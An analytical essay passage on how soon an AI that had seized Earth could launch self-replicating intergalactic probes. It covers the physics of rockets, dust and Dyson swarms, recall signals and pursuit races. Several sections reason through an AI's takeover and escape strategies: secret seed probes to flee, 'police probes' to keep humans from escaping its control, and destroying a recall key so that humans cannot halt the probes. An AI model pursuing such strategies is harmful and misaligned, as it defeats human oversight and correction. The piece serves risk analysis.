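Armstrong and Sandberg think that their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust are the most vulnerable. They assume that a fission rocket can burn 90 per cent of its uranium, but say that present reactor designs could reach a little over 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, their equations give each probe a mass of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31, and the launch takes two days instead of half an hour. At 10 per cent, the fleet would weigh more than the Earth. An AI with such inefficient rockets could still send probes of about 130 tonnes that brake from a fifth of light speed, though they would reach far fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg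 also point out that they have left out ways of braking that need little or no fuel, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the destination galaxy's magnetic field.

The fuel must also last the journey. The proposed fusion reaction uses tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, but the longest trips take billions. Deuterium and helium-3, which Ellery lists as the fuel of the Daedalus starship design, could replace the tritium reaction, since both are stable and release about as much energy. Uranium-238 and thorium could replace uranium-235 because they decay much more slowly, but the probe would need a reactor that could turn them into usable fuel on arrival.

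Armstrong and Sandberg say it would be difficult to get beyond the Local Group if large dust grains between galaxies were ten times as common as they assume. But by their formula, forty probes per galaxy at 99 per cent of light speed would still be enough for galaxies out to about 1.4 billion light years, a region with some 5 million of the galaxies they count. At 80 per cent of light speed, 22 probes per galaxy would cover the full original range, provided that the probes really could be so thin.

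Space inside the Milky Way contains much more dust than the space between galaxies, and Armstrong and Sandberg accept that a launch straight from the sun to other galaxies may not work. Hoang (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, studied a gram-scale craft flying to the nearest star at a fifth of light speed. He found that dust would wear away about half a millimetre of the craft's surface after it had passed through 3 × 10¹⁷ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre. A probe heading straight out of the Milky Way's disc has to cross roughly a thousand light years of gas. If the gas has one atom per cubic centimetre and the damage grows in proportion to the gas crossed, the probe would lose about 1.6 metres from its front. If the damage also rises in proportion to the energy of the grains, a probe at 99 per cent of light speed would lose several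 hundred metres, far more than a 5-kilogram probe could spare.

Specialists disagree about how well a shield would work. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) suggests that a fairly light magnetic system could protect a craft from gas, but that probably only a thick, massive shield would stop dust. Above 30 per cent of light speed, more than 100 dust grains would strike each square metre every second. One remedy it proposes is a layer of ice that refrigerated tubes would regrow as the dust wore it away. *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) gives a more optimistic assessment of light sails, in which a craft that folded its sail after accelerating could in principle travel thousands of light years through the galaxy without major damage.

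Armstrong and Sandberg's answer is to set up staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way and launch the fast probes from there. At a tenth of light speed, reaching a staging point 10,000 light years away would take 100,000 years. Only a trivial share of the reachable galaxies would be lost in that time, but the mass launch would come 100,000 years after the first probe left the solar system. A probe could also avoid most of the dust in its destination galaxy by braking before it entered. This would matter most in galaxies rich in heavy elements, which *Galactic Traversability* (2021) describes as the dustiest and which would also have the most raw material for replicators.

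The probe's hardware would have to work after millions or billions of years in space, and no machine has come close to that. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) notes that our own interplanetary probes would take about 100,000 years to travel as far as the nearest stars, and that their power supplies would fail long before then, but treats this as an engineering problem. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly argue that if a probe can lie inert on the way to another star, it can probably do so on the way to another galaxy. That is a big extrapolation, since radiation damage builds up over time. Travelling at 99 per cent of light speed would help a little, because only about a seventh as much time would pass on board as at home. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that surviving so long might prove impossible, but add that the limit would have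 to apply to every technology anyone could ever invent.

A cautious sender could avoid many of these problems by sending slower probes. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) argues that robotic craft could use black holes to reach a tenth of light speed and travel to Andromeda in around 70 million years. At that speed, the grains do less damage and the rocket needs much less fuel to stop. The lowest-risk version of the argument therefore assumes slow expansion into a small part of the affectable universe, which would still contain millions of galaxies.

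### How far self-replicating machinery has come

Nobody has built a self-replicating machine that could work in space. Ellery's group at Carleton University in Canada is trying to make the main parts of one. Ellery reasons that a machine able to print electric motors and electronics from local materials could in principle make any other machine, because motors and electronics provide all the movement and control a machine needs.

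By 2022 the group had printed a prototype electric motor, though it still had wound coils and needed some assembly by hand. They had also put molten aluminium directly onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing metal and plastic parts together, and had used a printed motor to move a pair of jointed panels. They had not yet printed any vacuum tubes, which Ellery wants to use instead of silicon chips because they need only a few materials and much less demanding factory conditions. *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, describes continuing work on the motor.

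Besides making each of its parts, a replicator must obtain all its materials from its surroundings, collect more energy than it uses and carry a complete description of itself. Engineers call this closure. A machine that can make 99 per cent of its own parts will stop copying itself when it runs out of the other 1 per cent, and adding equipment to make those parts gives the machine more parts to copy.

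Work on manufacturing in space is at an earlier stage. *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (2026) describes recent techniques for making structural components directly from lunar or Martian soil with microwaves or a binding agent. According to *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026), several studies have shown that construction elements can be made from simulated lunar soil. These parts are useful for landing pads and radiation shields, but they are far simpler than a motor or a computer. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes a more ambitious plan for a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-tonne seed. In another, by Philip Metzger and colleagues, robots on the Moon would first make machines at the technological level of the 1700s and then improve them with the help of deliveries from Earth. The team thought this could produce a self-replicating industry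 in a few decades.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls self-replication a near-term capability. He means large machines, which he thinks are more feasible with present human abilities than the microscopic probes others have proposed. If the first replicators weigh hundreds of tonnes, the relevant estimates are those in centuries and millennia, not the six-hour one, until someone makes a much smaller replicator. An AI that was much better than humans at engineering might do this quickly, but we can't tell from present machines how quickly.

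### Small seeds

The first launch could be much smaller than anything in Armstrong and Sandberg's table. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) considers how an advanced civilisation might spread without attracting attention, and imagines a 10-kilogram AI "seed" travelling at 1 per cent of light speed. Its kinetic energy would be about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in about half a day, so a launch would not need a Dyson swarm. Braking would also take little fuel. By the rocket equation, the seed and a fission rocket to slow it would have a mass of only about 13 kilograms before braking, if anyone could build a rocket that small.

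Such a seed would take about 400 years to reach the nearest star and 10 million to cross the Milky Way. It would be too slow to claim much outside the galaxy, but if it could eventually build a Dyson swarm around another star, it could carry out the mass launch from there.

Ivliev thinks seeds would not need to copy themselves completely. They could repair themselves, scavenge materials and carry spare parts. In his example, 10,000 seeds grow to between a million and a billion over a few million years, so each original seed has between 100 and 100,000 descendants. For any part its descendants could not make, the original would have to carry one copy for each of them. This would be hopeless for a heavy motor but perhaps not for a computer chip, since 100,000 chips of 1 milligram each weigh only 100 grams. Light spare parts could therefore solve some of the closure problem.

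He expects the seeds to be hard to detect because they would be small and dormant most of the time, would rarely communicate, and would give off little waste heat. He is an independent researcher, and his paper is a conceptual argument about detecting alien probes from far away. A launcher in our own solar system would be easier to spot because each launch would release about as much energy as a small nuclear bomb, but people would still need working instruments and a reason to look.

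Ivliev says that no present system can copy or repair itself in space without supplies from Earth. He guesses, without claiming much confidence, that humanity is 50 to 200 years from an autonomous space industry that could launch seeds.

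## How soon after a takeover probes could leave

Ivliev guesses that humanity needs 50 to 200 years to build an industry that can launch small seeds. An AI that had taken over Earth might be quicker, depending on what it wanted to launch. Sending one probe to a nearby star takes as much energy as people already produce in a year or two, while sending probes to every reachable galaxy takes a sizeable share of a star's output. The single probe could leave decades before the mass launch, and it might be enough for the AI's purposes, since the mass launch could then follow from another star.

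### The energy for one probe

At half the speed of light, Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission probe has a kinetic energy of 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules. A launcher that turned half its energy into motion would use almost 10²¹ joules. The world's total energy supply in 2025 was just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), so one launch would use more than a year and a half's supply. The 15-tonne fusion probe would use about three years' supply. The 5-kilogram antimatter probe would use about 1 per cent of a year's supply, if factories could make antimatter with almost no waste. Ivliev's slow seed would use about five seconds' supply.

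Launching the full fusion fleet at the same efficiency would take far more energy, about 4.6 billion years of the world's present energy supply, and only a star gives off that much in a reasonable time.

Even for a single fast probe, delivering the energy quickly enough would be harder than producing it. The 14-million-kilometre coilgun for the 35-tonne probe would have to deliver all its energy in about three minutes, at about 300,000 times the world's current rate of energy use. Gentler acceleration would reduce the power but lengthen the barrel. A coilgun that gave Ivliev's seed the same acceleration as the 35-tonne probe would need a barrel of about 4,600 kilometres, still far longer than any yet built. So an AI that seized today's industry would have enough energy for a first launch but no launcher and no replicator to put in the probe.

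### Taking Mercury apart

For the full launch, Armstrong and Sandberg propose building a Dyson swarm from Mercury's material. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, which power automated mines and electromagnetic launchers. The launchers throw rock and metal into space, where factories turn them into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up mining so that more collectors can be built.

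They assume that the collectors deliver a third of the solar energy that hits them, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material, and that half the material is suitable for collectors. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules. Each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit. On these assumptions, the machines finish taking Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. They think that a major government could start a small mining operation like this with present technology, though at great cost, and that the full project is the same operation with complete automation.

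The five-year delay largely determines the result. A simple approximation to the paper's model, which does not appear in the paper, shows why. At Mercury's distance from the sun, one square metre of collector delivers about 3 kilowatts. A tenth of that power can lift about 1,050 kilograms of material a year, and half of this material, at 3.9 kilograms per square metre, makes about 135 square metres of new collector. The growth rate, r, is therefore about 135 a year. If new collectors started work at once, the swarm would grow from one square kilometre to its full size, about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, in three and a half months.

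But the collectors that start work today come from material that a smaller swarm lifted some time ago. If the delay is τ years and the swarm grows at a steady exponential rate λ, the earlier swarm was smaller by a factor of exp(−λτ). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

λ = r × exp(−λτ).

| Delay τ | Doubling time | Time until the swarm can launch one 35-tonne probe a year | Time to the full swarm |
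|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 months | 17 years | 70 years |
| 5 years | 8 months | 9 years | 39 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 2.5 years | 11 years |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 18 months | 6 years |

For a five-year delay, the formula gives 39 years instead of 31, partly because it includes the time until the last collectors are working rather than stopping when the last rock has left Mercury. The starting size matters much less than the delay. Starting with a tenth of a square kilometre of panels would add only a little over two years for the same five-year delay.

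In this model, only energy limits growth. In practice, the mines, launchers and factories would have to multiply as fast as the collectors, and a shortage of any one would slow growth. The one square kilometre of panels also understates the starting point, because a complete automated industry has to come with it.

Heat is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core, and *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, criticises this part of their plan. By a rough calculation, overcoming Mercury's gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, nearly all of it in the last four years of the 31-year schedule. If the launchers waste just a tenth of their energy as heat, the surface would have to be hotter than 4,000 kelvin, enough to boil iron, to radiate that heat away. If the factories are on the surface too, it would have to be about 13,000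 kelvin, more than twice the temperature of the sun's surface. The machines couldn't work at these temperatures, so the last part of the schedule is not credible.

The heat problem delays the swarm much more than the launch. If the factories are in orbit and the machines on Mercury can tolerate 1,000 kelvin, the planet could supply about 0.04 per cent of a full swarm each year. Completing the swarm at that rate would take about 2,500 years, but one year's production could power the launch of the entire fusion fleet, with its 30-gram replicators, in less than two years. By the formula, a swarm with a five-year delay would reach 0.04 per cent of its full size about 31 years after the start. Asteroids would ease the heat problem further, because many small bodies have far more surface to radiate heat from than one planet of the same total mass. With 500-tonne replicators, the mass launch would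 still take thousands of years, even if the swarm were complete.

A plan closer to present technology is slower. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes building a small swarm from Mars, and estimates that a swarm that could power Earth would be ready about fifty years after the first spacecraft. That swarm would supply enough energy to launch one of the fission probes about every year and a half.

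### How fast industry could grow

All the times in the table start from the day an automated industry begins work on Mercury. An AI would have to create that industry first, and researchers disagree about how long this would take. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) suggests that a fully robotic factory able to copy itself may come only in the very distant future, from a civilisation that already has a Dyson sphere. Until then, astronauts would have to guide and closely monitor any self-copying factory. If the machines do need that supervision, this would delay an AI only until it could do the astronauts' job itself.

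The argument that probes could leave soon after a takeover starts with how much AI could speed up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what happens after AI systems can collectively do almost all the research that people do by thinking. Their model of technological progress includes diminishing returns, both because ideas become harder to find and because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Even so, a roughly 600-fold rise in total research effort over ten years would produce as much progress as a century at the recent rate. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade, which is a rise of about ten million times.

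They accept that research needs equipment and physical work as well as thinking, and that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. To allow for this, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still far below their conservative projection, and conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. If that applied to space technology, Ivliev's 50 to 200 years would become 5 to 20.

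AI might not speed up all research equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. Developing probes involves both kinds of work. An AI could design a rocket in simulation, but directly testing whether a machine still works after twenty years in space would take twenty years. An AI might skip such tests and send many probes of different designs, accepting that some would fail.

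Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, examines how fast an economy could grow with no new technology except AI that can do human work and control robots. He uses the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest possible rate of expansion if machines replaced the workers. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years when construction time is included. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories are useless without extra workers.

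An AI in charge of the economy could come closer to that maximum than any human government, because it would not have to give people four-fifths of the output. But Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, because there are few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. He expects electricity generation to double in about four years, and again in another two. He thinks factories might well employ more people during this stage than before. An AI that took over before robots were common would therefore have to keep a large human workforce alive and working for several years. An AI that took over later, when robots already ran the factories, could start on space industry almost at once.

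Growing from the world's present energy supply to the output of the full swarm takes about 43 doublings. A swarm 0.04 per cent of that size could launch the fusion fleet in under two years, and reaching it takes about 31 doublings. At one doubling a year, that is 31 years plus Binder's slow start. At one doubling every three years, the current average for robot production according to Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up*, it is more than ninety years. Both figures extrapolate from factories on Earth to factories in space, where machines have no air or running water. Binder does not expect technology to stay the same for more than a few doublings, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could eventually double every few months.

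Epoch AI finds that robot output cannot rise much above its current trend until new factories open. It also finds that humanoid robots are currently limited to about 500,000 a year by the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of the start. Both can be right, because Epoch describes present suppliers and expects the limit to rise, but robot makers would need many times as many reducers before Binder's boom could happen.

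Binder also answers some general objections. If machines could do all but one task in twenty, he says, everyone could work on the remaining one, so production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. He thinks cheap oil would run out but solar and nuclear power could replace it, with doubling times nearer two years than one. Regulation would slow growth, though he doubts that every country would comply. Regulation would no longer matter after a takeover, although sabotage might slow growth.

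No present system could do any of this by itself. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but he says that current systems are not close to doing everything a human worker can and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Past data suggest a good chance that it does, but the true gain could be smaller, and other limits would eventually stop the process.

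Forecasts of when AI will match human workers differ by decades. Binder says nobody knows whether it will happen in 2030 or 2050, while MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in March 2025 that AI would probably match human research within two decades and possibly well within one. A later date would not lengthen the gap between takeover and launch, and might shorten it, because the AI would probably inherit more robots and better rockets.

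### Whether the AI would hurry

An AI that could launch probes might wait. A year's delay would put only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of its reach. But if it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year that humans or another AI will overthrow it, the expected loss from that risk is 50 million times greater than the loss from a year's delay. It should then wait another year only if the extra work would raise the probes' chance of success by more than about 1 per cent of its current level.

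As the AI's hold on Earth becomes more secure, this risk falls and the AI has less reason to hurry. An AI that had nothing to fear might spend centuries improving its probes, whereas one that expected a counter-attack would launch whatever it had. The delay between takeover and launch is therefore likely to be longest when humans have the least chance of using it to fight back.

An AI that feared defeat could send a few probes early as insurance while it kept working on a mass launch. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that criminal or oppressed groups might use probes to escape from a dominant power, and that an escape takes far fewer probes than a mass launch. An AI losing a struggle on Earth would have the same motive, so in principle a probe could leave before any takeover, or after one had failed. But a hunted AI would find it very hard to build a launcher millions of kilometres long in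 secret, so a small, slow seed probe is a more plausible means of escape.

Even an AI that has little use for the stars may have reason to send probes before its rivals do. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilisations that would all be content to leave the universe empty, but each fears that another will take it and use its resources against them. Sending probes takes only a small share of the resources of anyone with a Dyson swarm, so each decides that it is safer to go first. A ruling power might also send "police probes" across most of the universe to stop dissidents from settling there. An AI could do this to keep humans, or AIs with other goals, from escaping its control.

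This argument supports launching at some point more strongly than it supports launching soon. Five years would hardly ever matter against an alien civilisation millions of light years away, but a few years could decide the outcome against a rival on Earth. Under the approximation for Mercury with a five-year delay, a party that began its swarm five years before another would have more than a hundred times as much power while both kept growing.

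The AI's goals could also keep it in or near the solar system. An AI that wanted only to keep a certain set of computers running, or to finish one enormous calculation, might need only the solar system's resources, though it might still want more to protect what it had. An AI that cared only about the next thousand years would gain nothing from Andromeda, which is about 2.5 million light years away, and might send probes only to nearby stars. Nobody knows how likely a misaligned AI is to have such goals, but the argument about resource capture fails for any AI that does, unless it expands anyway for fear of rivals.

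An AI with unlimited ambitions has a different reason to hesitate, which is Benford's worry that distant copies could become competitors. A message to Andromeda and the reply would take 5 million years, so the AI could not usefully supervise a copy there. Armstrong and Sandberg think that direct launches reduce this danger. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a species spreading in short hops will evolve towards ever faster expansion, because the colonies that move on quickest leave the most descendants. Direct launches involve so few generations that this evolution has much less opportunity to occur, and a central authority could keep control more easily.

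That deals with changes from one generation to the next, but a colony could also change its own goals over millions of years without building any new probes. And if the AI made a mistake when it wrote the first probe's goals, a mass launch would send the same mistake to every galaxy. The AI would have to make sure that a powerful machine out of its reach would keep sharing its goals, which is the problem its own makers had failed to solve. Since it would lose so little by waiting, a secure AI might reasonably postpone the launch until it had solved that problem. It could also send simpler machines that wait for instructions, like MacAskill's. Those would be less likely to develop goals of their own, but they would have to obey messages from home, and the AI would need to be sure that nobody else could send such messages.

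## Whether a launched probe can be recalled or overtaken

An order to stop travels at the speed of light, so it will normally reach any probe eventually, but it may arrive after the probe has landed, and it is of little use if the probe isn't receiving signals. A faster spacecraft could also overtake the probe and settle its destination first. For distant targets, even a slightly faster spacecraft can do this after launching much later.

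### Sending an order after a probe

Suppose a probe leaves at a constant speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light, and someone sends a radio signal after it T years later. After t years the probe has covered vt light years and the signal has covered t − T. The signal draws level when these distances are equal, which happens

t = T/(1 − v)

years after the launch. With a delay of one year, the signal catches a probe travelling at half the speed of light 2 years after launch, and one travelling at 80 per cent after 5 years. At 99 per cent it takes 100 years, by which time the probe has gone 99 light years. If that probe were bound for the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, it would arrive almost a year before the signal.

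A late order could still do some good. A signal sent T years after a probe arrives at most T years after it, and the gap shrinks the farther they travel. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, says a new colony would need about 40 years to bring local resources into use. An order sent within a year or two of launch would therefore reach a colony that had barely started building.

A recall would work only if the probe's designer built it to receive and follow commands. The probe would need a working antenna and enough power to run it, perhaps for thousands of years. Its motion away from the transmitter would also stretch the signal. At 99 per cent of light speed, a radio wave would reach the probe at about a fourteenth of its original frequency. Ord says that today's television broadcasts will travel to the edge of the affectable universe but may be too faint and too stretched to detect there.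 A recall signal would need a powerful transmitter aimed at each probe or its destination.

A recall switch could stop a probe either when it receives an order to stop or when it no longer receives regular permission to continue. With the second design, humans who recaptured the solar system could halt the expansion just by switching off the transmitter, so an AI that feared losing its home base would have good reason to avoid it. With the first design, the AI could make the probes ignore any order that lacked a secret cryptographic key, so humans who seized the transmitter would also need the key. If the AI destroyed the key after launch, it could not recall the probes, even if it changed its mind or someone tried to force it.

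### Sending a faster probe after it

If nobody can give the probe an order it will obey, the alternative is to get to its destination first. Let a chaser leave T years after the probe and travel at a higher speed u. To reach a target L light years away, the probe takes L/v years, while the chaser arrives T + L/u years after the probe's launch. The chaser wins if

L > D, where D = T × uv/(u − v).

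Sandberg uses the same rule in a different form. D is proportional to the head start, so it only needs to be calculated for a head start of one year.

| Speed of first probe | Speed of chaser | D for each year of head start | Longest head start the chaser can make up before Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 80% | 1.3 light years | 1.9 million years |
| 50% | 50.1% | 250 light years | 10,000 years |
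| 80% | 99% | 4.2 light years | 600,000 years |
| 99% | 99.9% | 110 light years | 23,000 years |

Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, is close by the standards of the affectable universe. At greater distances, the chaser needs even less of a speed advantage. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a group travelling close to the speed of light should be willing to wait a year to gain about a billionth of light speed, or 30 centimetres per second.

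A head start mainly protects an AI's claim to nearby resources against a faster rival. If an AI launched probes at 99 per cent of light speed and a rival launched its own a thousand years later at 99.9 per cent, the AI would be first to everything within 110,000 light years. That covers the Milky Way and some of its small satellite galaxies. The rival would be first everywhere else if it could send probes to as many places.

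The formula still holds in expanding space if comoving distance replaces ordinary distance and conformal time replaces ordinary time. Conformal time measures a period by how far light travels during it, in comoving light years. Light therefore always covers one comoving light year per conformal year, and a probe that keeps to half the speed of light always covers half of one, so the derivation is the same as before. Conformal years and ordinary years are practically the same length at present, because space hardly expands in a few thousand years.

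Ordinary time may go on for ever, but only 16.5 billion years of conformal time remain, and a chaser that hasn't drawn level by then never will. It has to leave within 16.5 × (1 − v/u) billion conformal years of the first probe, where v is the probe's speed and u is the chaser's. A chaser at 80 per cent of light speed has about 6 billion conformal years to set off after a probe at 50 per cent, while one at 99.9 per cent has about 150 million to set off after a probe at 99 per cent. A recall signal is in effect a chaser at light speed, with u equal to 1, so it must leave within 165 million conformal years to reach a probe that keeps up 99 per cent of light speed.

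Checking that a probe has obeyed is harder than sending the order. Ord points out that nothing that travels more than half the radius of the affectable universe, about 8.25 billion light years, can ever return or send a signal home. The limit is closer for slower probes. A probe travelling at half the speed of light can eventually reach galaxies 8.25 billion light years away, but it can report home only from within 5.5 billion light years, a region that contains about 30 per cent of the galaxies it can reach. The sender would never find out whether probes sent to the rest had arrived or what they did there.

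### When it pays to wait

The possibility of overtaking also changes when the first party should leave. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, describes an "incentive trap" in which travellers who expect faster ships have a reason to wait, and may never leave if they always expect faster ones. His "wait calculation" shows that there is still a best time to leave.

Suppose that today's fastest ship would take τ₀ years to reach the target, and that the speed of ships doubles every h years. A traveller who waits t years arrives after a total of

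t + τ₀/2^(t/h)

years. Each year of waiting shortens the trip by a fixed proportion. While the trip is very long, that proportion amounts to more than a year, so waiting pays. Once the trip is down to h/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 doubling times, another year of waiting saves less than a year of travel. Anyone who leaves at that moment arrives before those who left earlier and those who leave later.

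Centauri Dreams describes Kennedy's example of a 6-light-year voyage to Barnard's Star, which would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres a second. If speeds double every century, a traveller could wait 690 years and make the trip in 100, for a total of 790. In a passage that Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes, Kennedy puts the best departure date slightly earlier, about 635 years from now, when the trip would take 145 years.

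Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found much faster growth in the historical record, with top speeds doubling about every 15 years from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, there is no point in waiting once a trip takes less than about 22 years. Because a speed above half that of light cannot double, he also corrected the calculation for relativity by assuming that the energy given to the probe keeps growing instead. The best launch speed then rises with distance, from about 20 per cent of light speed for Alpha Centauri to 57 per cent for a star 16.6 light years away and close to 100 per cent for distant targets. Heller doesn't claim that the historical growth will continue, and he warns that small changes in the rate change the results dramatically.

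If his model is extended to Andromeda, the sender should wait until it can give each probe kinetic energy equal to about 480 times the energy contained in its mass. It may be that no probe could survive that speed. But at the historical growth rate, the wait would end only about 110 years after the first launches at 20 per cent of light speed, a negligible delay for a journey of 2.5 million years. A sender interested in other galaxies should therefore keep improving its probes until they reach physical limits.

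A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that technology doesn't improve while everyone waits, because somebody has to build the slow ship to learn how to build the fast one. This is a serious problem for a society that needs customers or voters to pay for each step. An AI that controlled the Earth's industry could build and test slow probes without needing those probes to claim anything.

Kennedy meant the calculation to apply to races as well. In a comment on the same site, he says that a group competing to colonise a world could end up last by leaving at the wrong time, and *The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy 2013) treats the departure date as a significant risk for colonisers. Sandberg goes further, concluding that rational rivals might all wait until technology has stopped improving, at which point the richest would win. The weaker party would then have a motive to launch early and in secret.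 An AI that did so before securing its position on Earth would be betting that nobody with better probes would be free to follow.

### The practical speed limit

In Sandberg's simplest race, two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see what the other is doing. The group with more resources sends probes of the same mass to the same targets as its rival, puts its extra energy into speed, and arrives first everywhere. The weaker group could send faster probes to a few good targets, but the stronger one could do the same. The weaker group therefore needs secrecy, or a choice of targets that its rival can't predict.

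But extra energy adds less and less speed as probes approach the speed of light. The table shows how much of a head start a chaser could make up on the way to Andromeda if each of its probes had twice the kinetic energy of the first party's probe.

| Speed of first probe | Speed with twice the kinetic energy | Head start made up before Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| 87% of light speed | 94% | 235,000 years |
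| 99.5% | 99.86% | 9,000 years |
| 99.995% | 99.9987% | 93 years |

The difficulty of stopping may limit probes to speeds well below the one in the table's last row. Even a perfect rocket that turned all its fuel into light would need a launch mass 3.7 times its payload to brake from 87 per cent of light speed. The ratio rises to 5.8 at 94 per cent and about 20 at 99.5 per cent, and real rockets would need far more mass.

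Dust limits light probes more than heavy ones, because a heavy probe can carry a thicker shield. A party with more resources can therefore gain some speed by making its probes heavier. Gas is harder to protect against. The thin hydrogen inside a galaxy hits a fast probe as a beam of high-energy protons, which Sandberg calculates would deliver about 46 kilowatts to each square metre of the probe's front at 87 per cent of light speed and 150 kilowatts at 94 per cent. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed, while a thin rod with a front of one square centimetre could reach 99.995 per cent before getting that hot. There is much less gas between galaxies, so heating matters most near the start and end of a journey.

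Nobody knows exactly where the practical speed limit lies, but it would apply to humans and AIs alike. If an AI launched a probe at that limit, a chaser could at best match its speed. When u equals v, the formula for D divides by zero, and the chaser never catches up. The first launcher then reaches every target first, even with a head start of only a day.

In that case, the late party can succeed only if some of the early probes fail. Sandberg describes probes at the speed limit as lottery tickets, since each side gambles on the other's losses in transit. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for 99 per cent of light speed, all 40 probes sent to each of the farthest galaxies fail about 27 per cent of the time, so a rival that sent 40 equally good probes soon afterwards could expect to arrive alone in about a fifth of those galaxies. At half the distance, its share would be well under a tenth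 of 1 per cent. Even then, the AI could probably expand from neighbouring galaxies into many of those its first probes failed to reach.

A launch is therefore final if the probes travel close to the practical speed limit or if nobody is left who can chase them. Whether anyone could give chase depends on events on Earth, specifically whether humans would be free to build anything after a takeover. Slow probes are the easiest to launch, but faster ones could overtake them. A probe travelling to Andromeda at a tenth of light speed would take 25 million years, and a rival at half light speed could leave almost 20 million years later and still arrive first.

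### Relaunching from the first colonies

A party can also raise its speed by collecting more resources on the way. Sandberg gives an example in which one group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and travels at 83 per cent of light speed, reaching a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. The second group can reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would need about 360 years. If it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch again at higher speed, it arrives after 214 years. It must spend at least 7 years gathering resources to overtake the first group, and it loses if it spends more than 40.

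That example assumes the second group can use new resources at once. If each new system takes 40 years to develop, as Sandberg suggests elsewhere in the report, the 214 years become roughly 254 and the first group wins. A 40-year delay makes no practical difference over millions of light years, so the strategy is much more convincing for races between galaxies. Sandberg also points out that the first group made a major strategic mistake, because it could have used its faster probes to settle the nearby stars itself.

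An AI would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human fleet chasing it would have to be faster than both the original probes and whatever the AI could launch from its first colonies. If the probes were Ivliev's slow seeds, which need more than 400 years to reach the nearest star, humans would at least have some time. A craft at 20 per cent of light speed would get there in 21 years, so humans could leave four centuries after the seed and still arrive first. Even if the seed got there, it would have to develop the system before it could launch anything faster. An AI driven off Earth after sending a few seeds would still have a chance of capturing resources outside the solar system, but it would not yet have taken any.

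Stopping on the way can also help a chaser that has no advantage in top speed, because a coasting probe loses speed as space expands and a relaunched one gets its full speed back. Suppose an AI's probe coasts away at half the speed of light, and an equally fast chaser leaves a thousand years later. The chaser stops once, about halfway, and takes 40 years to build a launcher and set off again. At the present rate of expansion, it would catch up after about 9 million years, some 4.5 million light years away. So at equal speed, the first launcher is sure to stay ahead only if both parties travel in the same way. A careful AI would let its own probes stop too, though that would mean more generations of copying and more opportunities for their goals to change.

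### Interception on the way

A tiny projectile could destroy a probe in flight, if anyone could hit it. If a probe travels at 50 per cent of light speed and a chaser follows at 80 per cent, the chaser approaches at half the speed of light in the probe's frame of reference. At that speed, a grain of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ kilograms delivers the 800 kilojoules that Armstrong and Sandberg treat as the most an unshielded probe could survive. One tonne of these grains, released behind the probe and spread at one per square centimetre, would cover a square about 42 kilometres on a side.

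The probe could easily leave its predicted path. A sideways push of one metre per second would carry it more than 30,000 kilometres off course within a year, and a small, cold object with its engine off would be extremely hard to find. The chaser would also have to find and intercept every probe, and a mass launch could include over a billion. Waiting at the destination is more promising, because the probe has to go there and its braking rocket would be bright. But the defender would have to arrive first, which still depends on the pursuit formula, and would then have to fight for the star system.

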